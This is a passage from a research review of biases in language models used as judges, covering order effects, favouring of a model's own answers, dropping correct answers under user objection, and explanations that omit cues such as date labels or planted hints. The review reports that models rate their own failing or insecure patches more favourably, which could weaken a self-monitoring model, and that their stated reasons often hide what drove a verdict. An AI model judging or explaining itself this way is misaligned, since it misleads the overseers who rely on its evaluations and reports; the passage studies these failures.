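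| Judge | School texts: close / far pairs | Inconsistent pairs won by first place | Essays: close / far pairs | Inconsistent pairs won by first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% / 90% | 61% | 74% / 85% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% / 96% | 97% | 62% / 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% / 92% | 89% | 65% / 94% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% / 97% | 89% | 77% / 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% / 46% | 100% | 19% / 53% | 100% |
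| Gemma-3-12B | 57% / 96% | 99% | 78% / 95% | 86% |

GPT-5.4-mini almost always fell back on the first text in one task and on the second in the other. Both Ministral models reversed in the same way, while the Gemma models fell back on the first text in both tasks. So whether GPT-5.4-mini favours the first answer depends on the task. The two tasks differed in the question, the texts and the length of the instructions, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the reversal.

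Gemma-3-4B's order consistency over all the pairs of school texts was 22%, which is too low to be due to chance. A judge that ignores order and picks X with probability p will make the same choice in both orders p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is always at least half.

The order of documents can also affect which one a model favours. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six models answered biomedical questions from two documents that contradicted each other. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, and for five of them the difference was too large to be chance. This result may not generalise, because in *The SMeL Test* one model did better with the trustworthy source first and another did worse.

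### Newer models and harder pairs

In the most recent figures for ordinary questions, order had little effect on the verdicts of newer models. Lukassen and colleagues used 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompt told the judges to ignore the order. For the five judges from 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol), swapping the two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, the figures were 37 and 21.

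They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. All eight showed a position effect of up to 24 verdicts in 100.

On harder pairs, though, even some of the strongest models depend heavily on order. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A typical design had about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed only 2% of them. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to say each time which design was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs.

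When a judge must choose one of two designs and picks the same position in both orders, it is right in exactly one of them, so the number of such pairs gives the order consistency. Opus 4.6 was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs, so its order consistency was 53%. By the same calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70%, Opus 4.7 77%, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86% each. The newer Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs, and its order consistency was above 80%.

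The errors followed a pattern, even though a score of 53% is close to chance. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. In 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its reasoning in that order described the planted flaw correctly, so the successes weren't blind picks of the first design. The model could identify the flaw when the flawed design came second, but still chose that design when it came first.

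Order also had an effect when the verdict stayed the same. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models, especially the Opus models, reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

These results are compatible with the small effects that Lukassen and colleagues found. Tampered ML uses pairs that are nearly identical in wording and excludes pairs that some models easily solved in both orders, which lowers every model's consistency. It also ran each order only once, so chance accounts for some of the inconsistency. The contrast is especially clear for Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 judged MT-Bench, the share of wins that went to the first answer was within half a percentage point of 50%, which gave little indication of how inconsistent the model would be on Tampered ML's pairs.

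Extra reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ebadian and colleagues found that each model they tested at several effort settings was right in both orders more often when it reasoned for longer, though the gains were smaller at the highest settings. Opus 4.6 scored 53% even at its maximum setting. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures may overstate the effect of order for those models in normal use.

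Scoring each design separately eliminates order effects, but it made every model 4 to 19 points less accurate than in the paired comparison. Opus 4.6 lost the least accuracy, as expected, since it had the most to gain from removing order.

### Close answers

The logistic model predicts that order will change more verdicts when the judge has only a slight preference. Brocai and Becker's table fits this prediction, since every judge was less consistent on close pairs than on far ones. They argue that such inconsistency often does little harm, because it hardly matters which of two about equally good essays wins. Gemma-3-4B ranked the school texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano did. Across their judges and tasks, consistency on far pairs was closely related to how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, but consistency on close pairs was not.

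That defence works for rankings of many texts, but less well when someone needs the right answer to one question, because two answers can look equally good to the judge even when one is false.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied how close the answers were by changing which models wrote them. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers from six models of very different ability and six more from Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders. On average, the judges were inconsistent about three times as often when the answers came from one model. GPT-5-Chat's inconsistency rate rose from 14.3% to 43.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 22.1% to 57.3%. The judges could declare a tie, so some of these inconsistencies are a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

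*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) is a more direct test. It had decision models pick from 20 options and also asked about each option separately, which measured the model's certainty without any effect of order. Shuffling the options changed more than a third of the answers when the model gave its top option a probability below 0.8, about 17% when the probability was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7% when it was higher. In over 90% of the changes, the old answer or the new one was among the model's top three options, so order mostly decided between options that the model already rated highly.

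Sometimes the effect of order is also visible only when other preferences are weak. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), models chose between two conflicting descriptions of a task. Order made little difference in five of the six kinds of comparison. In the sixth, the models found the two kinds of description about equally attractive, and they leaned towards whichever came second.

A pair is close here if the judge finds the two answers about equally good, which isn't the same as the question being difficult. The median judge tested by Norman's team changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, which has harder questions with definite answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, plausibly because they could tell which answer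 was correct, so the pairs weren't close for them.

### Proposed causes

Researchers usually look for the cause in how a transformer processes text, how it represents position, and what data it was trained on. None of the experiments above changed a judge's attention or position signals, so they provide only indirect evidence about the cause.

Most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on information only from the tokens before it. The first answer can therefore affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The verdict can draw on both answers, but their order has already affected how the model processed them.

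Ebadian and colleagues suggest something similar for their own results. They think that reading the flawed design first may distort how the model then judges the sound one, though they say they have no clear explanation. The model reasoned for longer and was less confident when the sound design came second, which fits this idea but would also fit others.

Causal attention can explain why order can affect the choice, but it doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in one task and the second in another, since the model processed text from left to right in both.

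Attention also needs information about each token's position. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its position. How well two tokens match then depends partly on how far apart they are. If distance tends to weaken the match, the second answer should have an advantage because it is closer to the verdict. That would fit the results for the essays, where most of the judges favoured the second answer, but not for the school texts, where all six favoured the first.

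An experimenter could test the distance explanation by putting filler between the two answers, which moves the first answer further from the verdict and leaves the second where it was. The filler would have to be neutral, without suggesting that the second answer corrects the first. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency to favour the later answer when the two are separated by words that do suggest this, such as "wait, let me think about it".

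A tendency like that may come from training data. People put corrections after mistakes, and written chains of thought often contain a wrong answer before the right one. A model trained on such text could learn to treat later answers as better. Other text, such as lists that begin with the best option, would have the opposite effect. Collections of judged answers can also link position to quality. The data that Lukassen and colleagues adopted always showed the better answer first, until they shuffled it. A model trained on the unshuffled data would learn to prefer the first answer.

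The best evidence that training matters comes from comparing Clef, one of the typed decision models, with Qwen3.8-27B, the model it was retrained from. Qwen3.8-27B had almost no position effect as a judge, while Clef changed more than 8 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Lukassen and colleagues caution that Clef also received its requests in a different form and wrote no explanation, so the training may not be responsible for the difference.

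Feng and colleagues compared six models trained for judging with the general models they came from. M-Prometheus-7B was inconsistent on 52.8% of answer pairs from a single model, compared with 81.5% for its parent. JudgeLRM-3B was inconsistent more often than its parent, at 75.7% compared with 68.7%. Their measure includes chance variation, so the improvement may come partly from verdicts that vary less at random. Some developers now train judges directly for consistency. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes methods that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders.

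Most likely, a model's architecture allows the order of the answers to affect its choice, and training and the task determine how strong the effect is and which position benefits. But nobody can yet predict from a model's design which answer it will favour.

### A model's own conflicting answers

Nearly all of these figures concern texts that the judge didn't write, namely school texts, student essays, research designs, and answers by other models or a mixture of models. No published experiment seems to show a model two of its own conflicting answers in both orders, with repeats, and report the position effect.

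The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, whose thirteen judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also written all six answers in the harder set. It was inconsistent on 26.9% of those pairs, compared with 8.7% when the answers came from six different models. Having written the answers doesn't seem to have made it unusually inconsistent, since it was the second most consistent judge on both sets, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Feng and colleagues didn't select its answers for conflict, and many pairs may have agreed on everything important. They also ran each order only once.

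A direct test might find that a model's own contradictions are among the cases where position has the largest effect. If a model answers Venice 60% of the time and Vladivostok 40%, and its preference stays about the same when it sees both answers, q is about 0.4. With a β of 1, moving Venice from first to second place would then cut its share of the verdicts from 80% to 35%.

The guess may be too pessimistic. A model can write a wrong answer and still recognise it as wrong next to the right one, as Qwen3-8B's success in choosing among its own solutions to competition problems suggests. An experimenter could test the guess by collecting pairs of conflicting answers, sorting the pairs by how often the model gives each answer, and running every pair several times in both orders, each time in a fresh prompt.

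## How to tell loyalty to an own answer from an effect of order

A fresh prompt presents both answers the same way, but in an ordinary conversation the first answer appears in the model's own turn, and the model may keep it for that reason alone. Suppose a model has answered Venice, and the user says that another run of the same model answered Vladivostok and asks which is right. A recency effect would favour Vladivostok, while loyalty, meaning here only a tendency to keep whatever appears to be the model's own answer, would favour Venice. If the two tendencies were equally strong, the model would seem to have neither.

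The logistic model can include loyalty with one more term:

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = q + β·s + γ·t + α·a.

The authorship term a is +1 if only X appears to be the judge's own answer, −1 if only Y does, and 0 if both or neither do. In the example, Venice came first, is the earlier answer and appears to be the judge's own, so the log-odds that the judge picks it are q + β − γ + α. If q and β are zero and γ and α are both 1.5, the judge picks each city half the time. Either effect alone would make the judge pick the favored city 82% of the time.

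To measure α, an experimenter keeps an answer's wording fixed and varies the turn it appears in or the label naming its author. The experimenter can also compare ratings from the model that wrote the text with ratings from models that didn't.

### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether models show choice-supportive bias, greater confidence in an option because they have already chosen it. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Most of the work used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which got about three quarters of the questions right.

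They didn't ask the model how confident it was. Instead, they took the scores x that it gave the letters a and b immediately after the words "My answer is:" and computed

confidence(a) = exp(x_a/τ) / [exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ)].

The constant τ, 3.3 for this model, makes the confidence match the accuracy as closely as possible, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. This method adds nothing to the conversation, so the experimenters could learn the model's first answer and its confidence without including either in the model's later input.

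In the second turn, the model saw the question again, with either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The message also gave advice from a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This advice agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or read "xx". The experimenters then asked for a final answer. They ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations of these conditions.

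Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. These averages cover all three kinds of advice:

| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None ("xx") | about 12% (implied by the average) | 0% |
| Agrees with first answer | close to 0% | 0% |
| Contradicts first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
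| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Most of the gap therefore comes from resistance to opposing advice. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Larger models showed a similar gap, of 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4o's gap differed in that it came mostly from trials without advice, where the model changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. When advice opposed its first answer, seeing that answer made little difference, and GPT-4o changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones.

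The July 2025 preprint gives these figures, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

The same experiment shows how far the model should have moved. If it gives b a probability of 0.8 and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a, Bayes' theorem gives

P(b | advice a) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as this rule prescribes when the advice opposed its answer. In the example, a change that large would lower its confidence in b to about 0.37 and reverse its choice. When the advice agreed with its answer, the change was close to what the rule prescribes, at 1.1 times. A general tendency to agree with others would have exaggerated the response to both kinds of advice.

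An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-option question gives no information. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model changed most answers in which its confidence was below 0.77.

The model gave too much weight both to its own visible answer and to opposing advice, and the two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. A researcher who tested only the visible condition might conclude that the model weighed advice quite sensibly.

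### Copying and authorship

A model that repeated the letter it saw would also appear loyal to its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right, so it wasn't copying blindly. It may still copy when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

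Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. A test of this used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the first answer and the relevant facts were both there. The gap remained, at 17.2% with the first answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The gap nearly vanished, with the model changing 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. They conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer, so the warning may account for some of the change.

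### Placing the same code in different turns

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models for what they call self-attribution bias, in which a model rates output more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn. In one task, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. A model gave its rating in the same reply as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch.

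Software tests showed which patches passed, so the experimenters could measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches scored 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply.

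The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches. Passing patches gained less, perhaps partly because they already had high ratings. In a related test on insecure code, models were up to five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own.

The bias was strongest when the model had just written the output it was rating. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches when the experimenters placed them in Claude's own earlier turn. Across pairs of models, the higher ratings occurred mostly when the same model wrote and rated the output. Placing an output in the model's own turn therefore doesn't explain the bias by itself. When the models rated essays they hadn't written, seven of the ten were harsher if the essay appeared as their own, and Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10.

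The experimenters varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code and found no consistent effect on the bias. Because of this bias, a monitor may score much better when a developer tests it on other models' code than when it judges its own.

### Errors that a model corrects only in the user's turn

A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own turn that it would correct in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in a reply that the model had to continue. The measure was

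blind spot = 1 − (correct final answers after an error in the model's turn) / (correct final answers after an error in the user's turn), with both terms as rates.

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% of errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

The two versions differed in more than authorship. After an error in the user's message, the model began a new reply. When the error was in its own turn, it had to continue a reply that might already look finished. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so much of the problem seems to be that models ended the reply without checking it. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many such second thoughts, had a small blind spot or did better with errors in their own turn than in the user's. This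 is compatible with the finding that extra reasoning left ratings of insecure code biased, because continuing a solution and rating a finished one are different tasks.

Tsui also measured how the internal activations of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, differed between an error in the model's turn and one in the user's turn. Subtracting that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn generally made it correct the error more often, while a random change of the same size mostly didn't. So whose turn the error is in affects correction, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of where the turn comes in the conversation. Tsui therefore claims an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

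The figure was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these when the errors appeared in a user's message. By design, they had missed all of them the first time, and Tsui didn't have them check again with the error still in their own turn. Some of the catches may therefore be due to looking again.

### Why a stated author seemed to matter in only one experiment

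In Kumaran's experiment, telling a model that an answer came from another model removed nearly all of its loyalty to that answer. In Khullar's experiment, which differed in several ways, statements about who had written a patch usually changed a model's average rating by no more than half a point out of 10.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Khullar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judged | A letter standing for a latitude | A code patch |
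| Where it stood | Apparently the model's own turn | The user's message |
| What the statement did | Credited the answer to another model | Credited the patch to the judge or another model |
| What else it said | Accuracy unknown | No comparable warning |
| Measure | Keeping or changing an answer | Rating out of 10 |

The simplest explanation is that a sentence can cancel the impression of authorship that a turn creates, but can't create much of one by itself. The material may also matter, because the judge can check the content of a patch but has little besides the source to judge a bare letter by. A small shift in preference can also reverse a forced choice between two nearly equal options, but would barely change a rating.

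The two results may also be closer in size than they look. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate such selections on a scale from 1 to 7. Labeling a selection "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its average score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. All ten models gave higher scores under the "your own selection" label. That shift is about 7% of the scale, and half a point out of 10 is 5%, so a stated author probably has a small effect on ratings.

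Even the direction of a label's effect can depend on what the judge is asked to rate. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

Varying where an answer appears separately from who is credited with it would settle much of this. An experimenter could put the same answer in the model's turn or in the user's message, and in each place credit it to the judge, to another model or to nobody, with the same information about accuracy each time. The experimenter may also need to control the role that the prompt gives the model. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, report that choice-supportive bias increased when agents perceived that they were in control and that it may be weaker in larger models.

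### Preference for one's own style

A judge might favour its own answer because of the answer's style, even when nothing indicates who wrote it. This is a preference between different texts, whereas choice-supportive bias and self-attribution bias can change the judgment of a single text. The preference is easy to overestimate, because a strong model's own answers may in fact be better.

One solution is to compare how a judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. Because the bias was present when authorship was hidden, shared style or a preference for the same kinds of evidence explains it better than stated identity does.

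*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, counting a preference as bias only if the judge favours its own wrong answer more than it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Hard questions make judges choose wrong answers of all kinds, and Chae and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that uncertainty on such questions accounts for roughly 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

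In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test, the models chose from ready-made sentences, which removed differences in writing style. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But other judges also gave high scores to the selections of Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent self-preference. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The models did have recognisable habits of selection, since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, but those habits weren't enough to produce a preference on this task.

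When one model wrote both conflicting answers, style would usually give neither an advantage. Style matters more when the model defends its answer against one from a different model, and an experimenter who ignores it could misread a preference for familiar prose as loyalty.

### When an earlier answer counts as evidence

Keeping an earlier answer can be sensible. If a model reasoned at length and the system then removed the reasoning, only the answer remains. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it, much as people sometimes infer that they had good reasons for a choice because they made it.

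This defence is weak for Gemma's answers about latitudes. Gemma had answered without written reasoning, and the question was still in the prompt. Its first answer was a random draw from probabilities it could compute again, so seeing that answer gave it no new information about the city. Its confidence still rose, but its accuracy could not have, because without advice it never changed an answer it could see.

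An answer from a similar model should also count as evidence, but Gemma seemed to give weight only to its own. One could defend this as reasonable because the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown.

The ratings of code are harder to defend. If writing a patch gave a model useful information about it, the model's ratings should have separated working patches from broken ones at least as well as in a fresh conversation, but they did so less well. The defence is strongest for reasoning models, because an earlier answer may come from a separate chain of thought, and agreement between two separate chains is a sign of reliability. Even then, the model should give the answer the same weight when it appears in someone else's turn with a truthful note about its origin.

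### When the user merely objects

Many models abandon a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models on multiple-choice questions and followed each correct answer with eight objections in random order. In some objections, they only asked "Are you sure?" or expressed disagreement. In others, they claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed or suggested a particular wrong answer.

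Claude 4.5 gave up its correct answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions (52%), DeepSeek-R1 on 40%, GPT-5.1 on 6% and GPT-OSS on 5%. These rates are higher than those for a single objection because they cover eight objections in a row. Most models usually returned to the right answer after at least two wrong replies. This isn't clear evidence of firmness, because the objections continued after the model had switched, and another "Are you sure?" could have pushed it back.

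Whether an objection includes a rival answer matters for separating this effect from recency. "Are you sure?" doesn't include one, so a model that changes its answer in response can't be favouring a later one. An objection that suggests a wrong answer adds both a later answer and the user's apparent opinion, and this kind caused the highest or second-highest rate of reversals in every model. Li and colleagues traced 338 of the 1,347 failures they classified to simple questioning or disagreement, so a rival answer isn't necessary for a model to fail.

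*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) covers a wider range of questions, including requests for advice. When a user challenged them, 14 models kept their claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and the much smaller DeepSeek 7B in 40%. A third of all replies contained an apology, but the model kept its claim in 59% of those, so an apology is a poor sign that the answer has changed.

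Some willingness to reconsider is reasonable, since people probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Li and colleagues objected only to correct answers, so every change was a mistake. A fair test would also include objections to wrong answers and count how many the model corrects. In an older experiment that Alnasser and colleagues cite, asking models "are you sure?" led them to reverse about 46% of their answers and lowered accuracy by 17% on average.

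A model can be too loyal to its answer when nobody objects and too quick to drop it when someone does. If a model has answered Venice and the user introduces Vladivostok with "I think you're wrong", the model may switch because of the objection rather than the second answer. Experiments that swap a model's earlier choice have the same problem, so a condition with social pressure but no swap is a useful comparison.

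## How to test whether the stated reasons drove the choice

When an answer's position or apparent authorship changes a verdict, the judge's rationale is usually about something else, such as accuracy or clarity. Calling such a rationale "post hoc" can mean at least three things, and a test for one of them may reveal little about the others.

### Three meanings of "post hoc"

A rationale is late if the judge writes it after the verdict. It is idle if its reasons didn't cause the verdict. It is reversible if reversing an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the answers, would have led the same judge to give opposite reasons.

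The judge that picked whichever city came last, then explained its pick, gave a rationale that was late, idle and reversible. A rationale can have some of these properties without the others. If a reasoning model writes five paragraphs and then gives the verdict it would have given without them, its reasons are idle but not late. A judge's reasons are idle but not reversible if it picks Venice in both orders because it learned the right fact, then justifies the choice by talking about coastlines.

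The word "reason" can mean a sentence in the rationale or the fact that the sentence describes. The fact may have influenced the verdict even when the sentence came too late to do so. An experimenter can therefore test whether a stated reason influenced the verdict either by changing the written reasoning or by changing the facts in the question.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If a judge writes ten sentences of reasoning but would already give its final verdict after two, the last eight probably did not affect the verdict, even though they came before it.

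*RFEval* (2026) gives a model altered reasoning that supports a wrong answer and checks whether the model's answer follows it. If it does, the answer is wrong, but the reasoning determined it. Across models and tasks, faithfulness on this measure had no clear relation to accuracy (the correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31). A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its stated reasons produce its verdicts.

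Tests that alter a rationale need a paraphrase as a control, since a change of wording alone might affect the answer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) includes this control for a model that used a rationale to help judge whether evidence supported a candidate answer. Paraphrasing the rationale changed the model's verdict in only 1% to 4% of cases, and removing it changed accuracy by at most one point. Rationales with factual errors had a larger effect, so a test that uses only corrupted reasoning may exaggerate how much ordinary reasoning matters.

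| Property of the rationale | How to test for it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Check whether the reasons come after the verdict | Whether the facts they cite influenced it |
| Idle | Cut or alter the written reasoning, or remove the cited facts from the question | What did determine the verdict |
| Reversible | Reverse an irrelevant cue and compare the reasons | Whether the reasons also had some influence |

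### Swapping labels and counting mentions

Most experiments on judges' rationales use a cue test, which has four steps:

1. Choose two answers and keep their wording and positions fixed.
2. Give each answer a label that should make no difference, get a verdict, then swap the labels and get another.
3. Count the verdicts that change.
4. Count the rationales that mention the label.

If the verdict follows the label and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out something that mattered.

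Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. In one version, they told the judge in the prompt that one text was written "recently (in 2025)" and the other "a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge had to return the number of the better text before giving a brief reason.

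They measured the effect of the label as

shift = P(first text wins | first is labelled 2025) − P(first text wins | first is labelled 1950).

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports the rates behind one of these figures, from an earlier test of two judges with the same labels. GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 72% of pairs when that explanation was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points.

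Both papers calculate a net shift, though they describe it as the share of verdicts that changed. If the judge picks the text labelled 2025 both times in a share n of the pairs, and the text labelled 1950 both times in a share o, then the shift is n − o, while the share of verdicts that changed is n + o. A shift of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

| Judge | Explanations: shift towards 2025 | Rationales that mention the date | Stories: shift towards 2025 | Rationales that mention the date |
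|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates in either set.

Any change to a prompt can change some verdicts, and labels for the author's gender show roughly how many. These labels altered the prompt about as much as the dates did, but no judge shifted by more than 6 points in either direction. Most of the shifts for dates were well above that, though Gemini's 9-point shift on the stories was only slightly larger.

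The zeros in the table are the clearest result. At least 30 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the explanations depended on the labels, but none of its rationales mentioned the labels. The 46% and 57% for Gemma and Qwen are harder to interpret because Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions across all the rationales, and some may come from pairs where the label didn't change the verdict. A better count would include only the pairs whose verdict changed.

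Mentioning a label also doesn't show that it affected the verdict. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its rationales for the explanations and Gemma in 25%, but the net shift in verdicts was −3 points for Qwen and zero for Gemma. Some individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. Still, an auditor who searched the rationales for mentions of ethnicity would have suspected these judges of a bias that doesn't appear in the verdicts, and would have missed GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

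Judges that did not mention the date label have a partial defence, because the prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, and a date is not a merit of the text. Nisbett and Wilson's interviewer then asked shoppers directly whether position had affected their choice. A similar follow-up question would show whether a judge denies the label's influence or merely leaves it out of a short answer.

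### A date is not an order of production

These shifts may come from the 75-year gap that the labels 1950 and 2025 suggest. A judge might favour the newer explanation because old explanations are often out of date, though that would be a poor reason when it can read both texts. A model produces its own conflicting answers minutes apart, or at the same time in separate conversations, so the shifts shouldn't be taken as evidence that it favours the later of them. This account fits the stories less well, since the newer label helped there too and a story doesn't go out of date in the same way.

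To test whether the order in which the model produced its answers affected its choice, an experimenter would instead have to swap labels such as "earlier" and "later", which would measure the time term in the logistic model.

### Cues in more recent models

The six models Marioriyad tested as judges are now old. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt included a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in 51% of cases. A hint that claims to give the right answer is a much stronger cue than a date, so these figures are better evidence of what rationales omit than of how easily irrelevant labels influence a judge.

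The same experiment shows why checking the models' verdicts matters as much as checking what their explanations mention. In another condition, the prompt contained three solved examples whose correct answer was always option B. No explanation mentioned this pattern, but the models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of the questions, so there was almost no influence for the explanations to mention.

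Faithfulness may be improving among open models. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports faithfulness scores on hint tests for 12 reasoning models. DeepSeek's score rose from 74.8% for R1 to 89.9% for the later V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's rose from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B.

### Five label conditions

Swapping two labels shows whether a judge follows them, but not what it would have chosen without any. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, therefore compared five conditions. Five small open models each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries:

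- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** one label says "language model" and the other names an older method that copies sentences from the document.
- **Flip:** the same two labels change places.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, then sees the correct ones and gives another.

In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "truth" labels were wrong about one summary in each pair. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. A judge therefore had little reason to prefer either summary, and a strong preference would suggest that the labels influenced its choice.

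With an ordinary prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges preferred summary 1 this many times out of 1,000:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
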